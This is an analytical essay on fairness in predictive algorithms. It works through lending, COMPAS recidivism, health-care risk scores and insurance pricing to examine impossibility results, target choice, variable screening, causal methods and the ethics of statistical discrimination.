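Suppose an employer receives applications from 100 younger men, 100 younger women, 100 older men and 100 older women, and interviews only the younger men and the older women. An auditor who compares only men with women finds that the employer interviewed half of each group. An auditor who compares only younger with older applicants finds the same. Neither comparison reveals that the employer excluded every younger woman and every older man.

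In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. It can arise without any intent by the employer. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common techniques for making models fair often met a fairness requirement for each attribute separately but still violated it substantially for combinations of attributes.

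Since there are too many combinations to check one by one, Kearns and colleagues define a class of subgroups and have an algorithm search it for the one that the system treats most unequally. They prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the known problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance even if no available rule is very good. The two are equivalent because belonging to a subgroup with an unusual approval rate helps predict who gets approved, and any rule that helps predict approval picks out such a subgroup. The problem is hard in the worst case, but standard machine-learning methods make it manageable in practice. A developer can then train the model against the search algorithm, adjusting the model each time the algorithm finds the worst-treated subgroup.

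Hébert-Johnson and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for calibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A model is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. They show that such a model exists for any collection of large groups, and that it only has to be slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Their algorithm starts with any model and searches for a group whose members default at, say, 26% when their predicted risk is 20%. It corrects those predictions and searches again. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends.

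This is a success for the data side, because fairness across many groups and accuracy improve together. It also limits the harm from the reference class problem. If two models disagree about many people, we can group the people to whom one model assigns a clearly higher risk than the other. The group's actual default rate can't match both models' average predictions, so at least one model is wrong about the group and we can correct it. This works for large groups, but we can't use it to find a single person's true risk.

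Someone still has to choose the collection of groups, and a minority too small for reliable statistics gets no useful guarantee. More importantly, multicalibration applies only to predictions. The lender's original model is calibrated for groups A and B, both districts and all four combinations of group and district, yet it still leads the lender to approve 80% of A and 20% of B.

### Why the criteria conflict

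Auditors who agree on the groups can still disagree about which rate to equalise across them. For a system that flags people as risky, precision is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag.

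For the lender, flagging an applicant means refusing a loan. The precision of its refusals is 25% in both groups, because everyone it refuses lives in district 2. But it refuses 17% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, and 77% of those in group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why this happens. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The system correctly flags pN × (1 − false negative rate) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives:

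false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the system makes no false positives or catches nobody. Suppose a tool for predicting re-arrest has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 40% in both of two groups, each with 1,000 people:

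| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People re-arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| People not re-arrested | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

People who will not be re-arrested are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. To bring that group's false positive rate down to 3.75% without changing its precision, the tool would have to miss 85% of the people in the group who will be re-arrested. Raising the other group's rate to 15% instead would make only half of that group's flags correct, compared with 80% in the first group.

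Risk scores face the same conflict even if nobody sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, start from the fact that calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. Suppose the people who have the outcome get an average score of x in both groups, and the people who don't get an average of y in both. Then for each group:

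p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

With base rates of 50% and 20%, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means that every prediction is perfect.

These are results about perfect equality, and an auditor might settle for small gaps. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate what happens in between. They consider models that are calibrated for the population as a whole and measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is a difference in outcomes between members of different groups who have the same score. Imbalance is a difference in average scores between members of different groups who have the same outcome. Each counts for more where both groups are well represented. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that:

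miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

The last term is a group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the total an unfairness budget.

In the lender example, group B makes up 63% of the applicants who would default and 47% of those who would repay, a difference of 0.156. The original model's mean squared error is 0.139, so its budget is about 0.0216. All of this is imbalance, because the model is calibrated within each group. If the lender deletes the district and gives everyone a risk of 17.5%, the imbalance disappears, but the true default rate is 13% in group A and 22% in group B. The budget rises slightly, to 0.0225, because the model is less accurate, and all of it is now miscalibration.

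More accurate predictions shrink the total, so the identity gives a good reason to want them. But it doesn't establish whether a given amount of imbalance is as bad as the same amount of miscalibration. Unfairness in opposite directions can also cancel out in the sum, and Elzayn and Goldin say explicitly that they do not mean this as a moral endorsement.

Adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of statistical criteria can certify fairness, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the groups' averages on some quantity, and groups can have the same average for every quantity on the list while differing on another. For example, two groups might have the same average income but different shares of people in poverty. A longer, well-chosen list reduces the largest difference that could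 remain, but can't guarantee that none does.

I would be careful about how much to read into this theorem, because any remaining difference between the groups counts as a violation. If the groups differed only in shoe size, a criterion that compared shoe sizes would fail, but nobody would have reason to complain. The theorem shows that we can't certify fairness by checking every possible comparison, so someone has to decide which comparisons matter.

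### The COMPAS dispute

These impossibility results became prominent because of a dispute in 2016 over the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts anyone with a medium or high score as flagged:

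| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of re-arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Both described the tool correctly. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, equal precision makes unequal error rates unavoidable. If the false positive rate and precision for black defendants matched those for white defendants, the tool would miss about 70% of the black defendants who were re-arrested. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, and finds that even a small difference makes it much easier to balance the error rates.

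The base rates are doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing mistake that raised the overall two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

At Berkeley, a finer division made the gap disappear, but when Chouldechova compared defendants scored by COMPAS who had similar numbers of previous offences, large gaps in false positive rates remained. Among all defendants who were not re-arrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Even if the adjustment had removed the gap, a critic could have objected that previous offences partly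 reflect where the police look for crime.

COMPAS also provides a real counterpart to Hu's Emily. Chouldechova found its scores approximately calibrated by race. But in ProPublica's analysis, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who relied on that calibration would overestimate the risk of a high-scoring woman of either race, unless something else about her offset the difference.

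### Whether calibration comes first

One way to resolve the conflict is to argue that only one of the competing criteria is really about fairness, but the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't identify which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute can appeal to this principle. It could mean that people who will behave alike should get the same score, which favours equal error rates, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, which favours calibration.

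The philosopher Brian Hedden gave the best-known argument for calibration in 2021, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hedden imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and who then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, gives that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nobody could ask for a fairer or more accurate method. Suppose the rooms turn out like this:

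| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, but the algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

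I think the example refutes the view that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. It gives less support to calibration as a requirement of fairness, which Hedden defends mainly by saying that a miscalibrated score would have different evidential value for different groups. Hedden also thinks that calibration is probably not enough for fairness. Sharad Goel, in a talk abstract reprinted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, likewise says that it provides little guarantee of equitable decisions. Suppose half of the people in district 2 have steady jobs and default at 10%, while the other half default at 40%. A lender that wants to avoid group B can choose not to ask about jobs. Its scores remain calibrated, but it refuses hundreds of members of B who are as likely to repay as anyone in district 1.

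Calibration can also require a model to use the protected attribute. In another of Hedden's cases, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B a 30% coin. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. Hedden would rather give up blindness to the protected attribute than calibration. For the lending platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues, that choice would mean fewer loans for black applicants, on worse terms.

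Critics also doubt that conclusions about coins carry over to people. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply arguing that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Other philosophers judge a criterion by how someone uses the score. A high false positive rate among black defendants looks unfair if a flag leads to jail, but much less so if it leads to help with housing or treatment. Hedden can reply that this objection is to the decision, and that the prediction may still be fair. That reply preserves the coin argument, but then a fair prediction doesn't settle whether the lender or the court has acted fairly.

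Hu objects that the people in Hedden's example belong to no group except their room, so nobody has to ask which group's rate applies to them. That question always arises for real people, who belong to many groups. A defender of calibration could claim only that scores mean the same on average for women and men. Hu grants that this may be true but finds it little comfort to Emily, whose own score may still be misleading.

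Another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, accepts that no criterion can hold for every group. His proposal, base rate tracking, requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences in their base rates, and he would apply it only to socially significant groups. In one of his examples, an insurer's tool gives old and young drivers with good credit the same score, although the old ones are safer. It makes the opposite mistake for drivers with bad credit, and the errors cancel out. Eva considers the tool fair because it doesn't systematically favour either age group. Hu replies that the old driver with good credit still gets a worse score than they deserve. Whether that driver has a complaint depends on whether age and credit together define a group that matters, which Eva would judge by the group's social, political, economic and historical importance.

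## How far better data can go

Adding information can do more for the lender with two districts than deleting variables, which removes information, or regrouping applicants, which only rearranges what the lender already has. Suppose the lender buys records of rent payments. The records add no information about district 1, but in district 2 they split each group into halves, one with a default risk of 12% and the other 38%.

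| | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Default rate | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 800 | 200 | 10% | $100 |
| District 2, good rent record | 100 | 400 | 12% | $80 |
| District 2, poor rent record | 100 | 400 | 38% | −$180 |

The lender now approves everyone except the people in the last row. It approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B, up from 80% and 20%. Its profit rises from $100,000 to $140,000, and the gap between the groups' approval rates falls from 60 percentage points to 30. The 400 members of group B who gain loans were already good risks, but the lender couldn't tell them apart from their neighbours. Much of the apparent conflict between fairness and profit may come from this kind of ignorance, which is the best argument for improving the data.

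Even perfect data would not close the gap, though. A lender that knew exactly who would default would still approve 87% of group A and 78% of group B, because the groups default at different rates. Repayment records can't show whether that difference is fair. People who think fairness only requires treating equally risky people alike will accept it, but those who blame it on past exclusion may not.

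More data can also widen the gap. Suppose only members of group A have formal leases in district 2, so the rent records cover nobody from group B there. The lender would find 100 more good risks in group A and none in group B. It would approve 90% of group A and 20% of group B, and its profit would still rise, to $108,000. A lender interested only in profit has a reason to buy either set of records.

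### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known practical repair of this kind is in health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In the health system they examined, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th. The software used insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

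Its scores were well calibrated for what it predicted, the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, that care cost an average of $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, in a sample of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, black patients in the very high-risk class had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients in that class.

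The cause was the choice of cost as the target. Care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care if they lack transport or can't leave work. Trust may also matter, since in one randomised trial black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was black.

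To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models the same way, again without race, to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The largest difference was in finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the model predicted cost, and 12.1% when it predicted illness. Predicting illness therefore makes a model less able to find a hospital's most expensive patients, but a hospital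 that wants to find its sickest patients has no reason to predict total cost.

The lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) reproduce the study's account of the manufacturer's response. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the same predictors and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

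The case has since influenced how people check medical models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* tells reviewers to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares possible targets. With data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, the tool could identify which of the three targets was least biased. However, it can only compare targets that someone has thought to measure.

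### When leaving a variable out helps

A biased target also changes which variables a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra variable can do harm when the model predicts a stand-in for the real outcome. Ordinarily, an extra variable either improves a prediction or does no harm.

Two people might each have been arrested twice, but in areas that are policed differently. If the police catch half of all offenders where the first person lives and a quarter where the second lives, two arrests suggest about four offences by the first and eight by the second. If where people live has little effect on how often they offend, the first is less likely to commit another crime. But a model trained on arrests that takes neighbourhood into account will give the first person the higher risk score, because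 people from heavily policed areas are arrested more often. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model does better without a variable if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the variable's correlations with the target and with the real outcome have opposite signs. They tested this on a synthetic version of the health-care data, using two models that predicted cost. One had 150 variables, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more black patients.

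Choosing columns succeeded here, improving both accuracy and fairness. This result also qualifies the case against deletion, which is strongest when the target is sound. But analysts usually can't observe the real outcome, so they must rely on a theory of how it differs from the target.

### The Input Accountability Test

An analyst with a sound target still has to decide which variables to use. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues give the best defence of screening them. They propose excluding a variable only if part of its correlation with a protected attribute is unrelated to the target.

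Their example comes from a 1977 Supreme Court case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. A prison system wanted strong guards but couldn't observe applicants' strength, so it set a minimum height and weight, which ruled out many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected height and weight as ways of measuring it. Bartlett and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test with three steps:

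1. Decide whether the target is legitimate. Here it is the strength that a guard needs.
2. Use past records to find how much of the variable the target explains. For height, this means fitting the equation height = α × strength + ε, where ε is the part of a person's height that strength doesn't explain.
3. Check whether ε is correlated with the protected attribute. If it is, leave the variable out of the model.

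In one hypothetical example, six men and six women apply for a job that requires a strength of 60 out of 100. Four of the men and two of the women are strong enough. All six men meet the height requirement and no woman does, so the requirement fails the test because it admits two weak men and excludes both strong women. A measure of muscle mass also makes four mistakes, but it wrongly rejects one man and one woman and wrongly accepts one of each. It passes, even though it accepts twice as many men as women, because twice as many men are strong enough.

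In a simulation with 800 employees, women were 35 percentage points less likely than men of the same strength to reach the height cut-off. For muscle mass, the difference was about one point and could easily have been due to chance. Excluding height loses some information, but it gives the prison a reason to look for a more direct measure of strength. The lender similarly gains by replacing assumptions about a district with rent records.

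The test depends heavily on its first step. If managers underrate women's strength and the prison uses their ratings as the target, a variable with the same bias can pass the test. The prison can detect this by checking the ratings against a measure it believes is unbiased, as Bartlett and colleagues do with muscle mass. Researchers exposed the health-care algorithm's bias similarly, by comparing cost with records of illness.

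An employer can also misuse an accurate test by setting the required score too high. If the prison requires a strength of 80 when 60 is enough, it excludes both qualified women but only one of the four qualified men. The error is in the threshold rather than in any variable, so someone has to examine the threshold separately.

Whether the lender's district passes depends on what creditworthiness means. If it means actually repaying, the district fails, because most members of group B who would repay live in district 2, while most of those in group A don't. This version of the test is close to a demand for equal error rates. If creditworthiness instead means having a low risk of default, and everyone within a district has the same risk, the district passes, because risk fully explains which district a person lives in and no correlation with group remains. Bartlett and colleagues lean towards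 this second meaning, since they warn that default is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness and suggest estimates based on theory or on borrowers' cash flow.

The test also has practical limits. It examines one variable at a time, and its designers leave combinations, which can be the strongest proxies, largely to later work. In very large datasets, even trivial correlations become statistically significant, so an analyst has to judge how large a correlation must be to matter. The test is also still a proposal, and *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* reports that US law has no clear test for variables that act as proxies for race.

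### Permitted and forbidden paths

Correlations don't show how a difference between groups arose. Causal methods try to represent how it arose with a graph that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Each path from group membership to the decision represents one way membership affects how someone is treated, and the analyst can permit some paths and forbid others.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. If department choice at Berkeley is a resolving variable, it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through department choice, but not directly.

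An analyst might take either of two attitudes to paths from the protected attribute to the decision. A sceptic forbids every path unless it passes through a resolving variable. A more lenient analyst permits every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. If a lender uses the applicant's district, and nobody has classified the district as either resolving or a proxy, only the sceptic would object.

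Kilbertus and colleagues also explain how to remove a proxy's influence when deletion wouldn't. Suppose earlier employers turned away people with foreign-sounding names, and such a name has cost applicants half a year of work experience on average. Deleting the name leaves this loss in the experience column. They instead give the model the name and choose the weights so that changing only the name, along with whatever follows from it, wouldn't change the prediction. If a proxy P changes a variable X by β, a linear model has to use them in this combination:

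X − β × P

Here P is 1 for a foreign-sounding name and 0 otherwise, and β is minus half a year. The employer therefore adds half a year to the experience of each applicant with such a name. Deleting the name would be enough if the name affected none of the other variables.

All this assumes that the analyst has the right graph. Different graphs can produce identical data, and Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, no criterion based only on observed data can determine whether the most accurate predictor relies on a forbidden path, even after someone has named the resolving variables. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods for inferring causal graphs to the same income records. Paths that matter for fairness were present, absent or undetermined, depending on the method.

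Better data or knowledge of the subject can reduce some of that uncertainty, but can't determine which paths are acceptable. Zanna and colleagues point out that education or neighbourhood may count as a legitimate link between group and outcome on one account, and as a proxy for accumulated disadvantage on another. *PopResume* (2026), which evaluates how AI models screen résumés, separates job-relevant qualifications from demographic proxies but notes that the moral interpretation of each path depends on its legal and social context.

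Newer methods leave the same decision open. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the approach to continuous attributes like age, and *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) to the output of language models. Both allow exceptions for business necessity, and someone has to choose those exceptions. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes institutions as deciding for themselves which paths are admissible. That should worry anyone using these methods to hold an institution to account, because a lender could classify its most profitable variable as resolving.

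### Removing the incentive to discriminate

A system barred from using an attribute often still benefits from guessing it. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026) proposes removing that benefit by changing the utility function, the formula for what the system tries to maximise.

The main example is an employer that values each new employee by the quality of their work multiplied by the hours they work. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer would gain by guessing from age and sex who was likely to take leave, even if it knew exactly how good each applicant's work would be. It could remove this incentive by counting only quality, or by adjusting the hours so that leave doesn't lower an employee's value. Several causal definitions of fairness miss the problem, because the leave comes after the application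 and can't have caused anything in it.

Jørgensen et al. define the requirement using the value of information. A variable has value if knowing it would strictly improve the result the decision-maker can expect. A utility function is fair if the protected attribute would have no value to someone who already knew the "essential features", such as quality of work in this example. The decision-maker doesn't need to know those features when deciding.

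The requirement doesn't always forbid using the protected attribute. Suppose a college cares only about ability, but schools mark one group's work too harshly. Ability is the essential feature, and if the college knew each applicant's ability, group membership would add nothing. But the college sees only grades, so it should use group membership to correct them.

Jørgensen and colleagues also argue against restricting decisions while leaving the goal alone. In their example, a university cares only whether applicants belong to a favoured group. A rule requires it to admit people of equal ability at equal rates, whichever group they belong to. Both groups have the same average ability, but ability varies less in the favoured group, so people of middling ability are more likely to belong to it. The university's best way to obey the rule is to admit only people of middling ability and reject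 the most able applicants from both groups. It complies fully while still pursuing its discriminatory goal, so anyone who wants an ethical constraint to limit decisions has to worry about such evasions.

Changing the goal sometimes requires only a small sacrifice. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants for 50,000 university places, the original goal was to maximise the number of graduates. The researchers chose a mathematics test score as the essential feature and placed slightly less value on majority applicants, so that group membership had no value once the score was known. Minority admissions rose from 11,057 to 13,114, while the number of graduates fell from 25,670 to 25,573. The data were invented, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real universities.

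However, a fair goal can't make up for poor information. If an employer hiring for heavy labour knows only the applicants' hair length, it will use that to guess their strength. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that any available policy would be fair in that case, so the employer also needs better data.

The lender with two districts satisfies their definition if repayment is the essential feature. Its profit depends only on whether it makes a loan and whether the borrower repays, so group membership would be useless to a lender that knew who would repay. Its original gap of 60 points is therefore compatible with a fair utility function. Someone who considers that gap unfair must either dispute that repayment is the essential feature or accept that a fair goal isn't enough.

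### Choosing data as an ethical act

Each of these methods relies on a moral judgment that isn't in the data. Somebody had to decide that a health programme should serve the sickest patients rather than the most expensive, that a prison may require strength, that choosing a competitive department can justify a lower chance of admission, and that employers shouldn't penalise parental leave. Ordinary technical checks don't supply these judgments. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the health-care algorithm would have passed a conventional evaluation because cost is reliable and easy to measure.

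Supporters of ethical constraints can reasonably call this a concession. But defenders of the data-side response can reply that the judgment was made through the choice of data. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm removed most of the measured disparity by changing what the model predicted, without a quota or a separate fairness rule. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of target perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm. In this case, choosing the target was an ethical decision, so it makes little sense to ask whether the ethics or the data came first.

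This reply works best when an institution has mismeasured something it already cares about. The health programme was supposed to help patients with complex needs, so a better target brought the software closer to its purpose. But the programme also aimed to save money, which helps explain why the new target still included cost.

The reply is weaker when the unfair target accurately measures what the institution wants. Bartlett and colleagues discuss lenders that could predict which borrowers won't shop around and charge them more. Such borrowers may live where few lenders compete or may have been refused before, and studies of lending find that this kind of pricing usually costs minority borrowers more. The lender wants profit, and its prediction may be correct. US courts accept differences in creditworthiness as a justification for unequal outcomes in lending, but not differences in shopping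 habits. A lender that gives up this target earns less from every such borrower, so it needs a commitment that it will keep even when breaking it would be profitable. Such a commitment is an ethical constraint, even if the lender implements it by choosing a different target.

The claim that choosing data doesn't secure fairness is therefore too broad if it includes choices guided by a moral judgment. Such choices can remove much of an unfair difference, and sometimes they also improve accuracy. After the lender buys the rent records, a 30-point gap remains, which perfect records could reduce to nine points. Those nine points would not be due to prediction error, so anyone who objects to them has to object to lending on the basis of accurate predictions.

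## Why acting on an accurate prediction can be wrong

Anyone who objects to the nine-point gap that perfect records would leave, or who wants an ethical constraint on accurate predictions more generally, needs an argument like this:

1. An accurate prediction gives the correct chance of an outcome for people who share certain characteristics.
2. Whether it is right to treat one of those people worse also depends on other things, such as what the treatment does to them and why their risk is high.
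3. These other considerations sometimes outweigh whatever the decision-maker gains by using the prediction.
4. So the accuracy of a prediction doesn't settle whether it is permissible to act on it.

Even people who defend statistical discrimination accept that acting on an accurate prediction can be wrong. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote a well-known defence of generalising about people, thought that a sound statistical relationship was ordinarily necessary to justify using a characteristic but "far from a sufficient condition". The quotation comes from *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026), a Harvard Law Review note on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based college admissions. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of university grades in a post for Econlib. Professors could predict more accurately by combining classroom performance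 with outside information, but they have promised to grade on classroom performance alone, and Caplan thinks it would be wrong to break that promise.

According to Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalisations about groups justify otherwise illegal discrimination. Starr adds that such discrimination is nevertheless widespread. Some diagnostic algorithms, for example, make it harder for black patients to get care than for other patients with the same symptoms.

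The real disagreement is about which considerations can outweigh accuracy, and how often they do.

### Three accurate prices

Three examples of pricing by risk help test the proposals. In each, the statistics are correct and the company only wants to cover its expected costs.

- A car insurer charges young men more because they make more claims.
- A lender charges by race. Group B is a racial minority, and in district 1 its members default at a rate of 14%, compared with 9% for group A. If the lender loses $800 on each default, it has to earn about $130 from each member of B who repays, but only $79 from each member of A.
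- A life insurer charges more to people who have had a heart attack, because they are more likely to die while insured.

*Choosing how to discriminate* (Loi and Christen, 2021) describes how insurers define fairness. To them, unfair discrimination means treating equal risks differently, so a price that follows risk is fair. This idea has some appeal, since charging everyone the same would make careful groups pay for other people's accidents. European law has nevertheless barred insurers from using gender since a court judgment in 2011. British men still pay more than women for car insurance on average, because insurers also consider the type of car and whether the owner has modified it.

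Many people accept the higher car premium, reject the race-based loan price and are unsure about the heart attack case. These reactions prove nothing by themselves, but an account of wrongful discrimination should either explain them or give us a reason to change our minds.

### Treating people as individuals

Suppose 80 of every 100 young men are careful drivers who each cost their insurer $400 a year, while the other 20 are reckless and cost $1,400 each. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each of them $600 to break even, so each careful driver pays $200 for other people's recklessness. He might complain that the insurer has judged him as a young man and not as an individual. The Supreme Court was sympathetic to a similar complaint in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma had set a higher drinking age for men than for women, partly to reduce drunk driving. The law restricted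 all young men below that age, though most young men don't drive drunk, and the Court struck it down.

Caplan defends the insurer in *The Truth Hurts*. He correctly points out that judging young men individually wouldn't lower their average premium of $600, because the reckless ones would pay more. He blames those reckless drivers for the careful driver's loss. But the careful driver has no control over them, and the insurer decided to group him with them rather than, for instance, with other owners of the same kind of car.

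Better information can sometimes remove the problem. Many insurers now offer to monitor speed, braking and phone use through an app or a device in the car. The Harvard note cites Consumer Reports figures for the median annual saving from monitoring: $145 for drivers under 45, $186 for black policyholders and $98 for white policyholders. Careful drivers have the most reason to sign up, so the savings may not be typical.

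Schauer's main objection is that even judgements about individuals rely on generalisations. American airlines can't employ pilots over 65, because age predicts worse vision and slower reflexes. They could test each pilot's eyes instead, but the result is useful only because people who see well in a laboratory today usually see well in a cockpit next week. In an everyday example from Liu and Liang (2020), we hear someone call another person "sweetie" and infer that they are a couple, but only because people who talk that way usually are. In Schauer's words, what looks like individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Similarly, a heart attack is a fact about one person, but it predicts an early death only because other people who had heart attacks tended to die early.

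Individual judgement can also be less accurate than group averages. Lippert-Rasmussen points out in *Private Discrimination* that a decision-maker who is bad at assessing individuals may treat them worse than one who relies on averages. An applicant facing a poor interviewer, for example, might reasonably prefer to be judged by the averages.

These replies refute the view that nobody should ever generalise. *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it*, a Times Higher Education review of Schauer's 2003 book, attributes to him the stronger thesis that people whose category puts them at a disadvantage have no grounds for complaint. The replies don't support that thesis, because we can choose which generalisations to use even though we can't avoid generalising.

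In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the philosopher and lawyer Benjamin Eidelson defends the requirement to treat people as individuals by interpreting it as a requirement to respect their autonomy, rather than to avoid generalising. This suggests taking account of what a person has made of their own life, and staying open to evidence that they have chosen differently from others like them. A car insurer that ignores a driver's 10 years without an accident would fail this test, but it could pass if it considered those years along with age and sex.

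But a lender could pass in the same way, by considering each applicant's repayment history along with race. Eidelson accepts this consequence. Section headings in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* state that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. So this account can explain why careless uses of race are wrong, but not why setting loan prices by race seems worse than charging young men higher premiums.

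### Demeaning treatment

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, that is, treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether it demeans them depends on history and social context, not on what the decision-maker intended.

This matches how people commonly react to all three prices. A higher car premium for young men implies that they drive badly, not that they matter less. Few people would feel insulted by a higher premium after a heart attack. But where lenders have long shut out a racial minority, charging its members a separate price easily suggests that they are second-class customers.

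The Harvard note argues that predicting from race is wrong even when the prediction is accurate, with narrow exceptions for dangers as grave as violence in prisons. It starts from its "racial equality axiom", that race doesn't cause any morally relevant trait except through the way society treats people. Race in itself is therefore never a reason to treat someone differently. But no real correlation is perfect, so a decision-maker who predicts from race will sometimes treat people as if they had a trait they lack, merely because of their race. The note doesn't extend the axiom to sex, because it holds that sex does cause some relevant differences, for example through testosterone. Higher car premiums for young men could therefore be acceptable.

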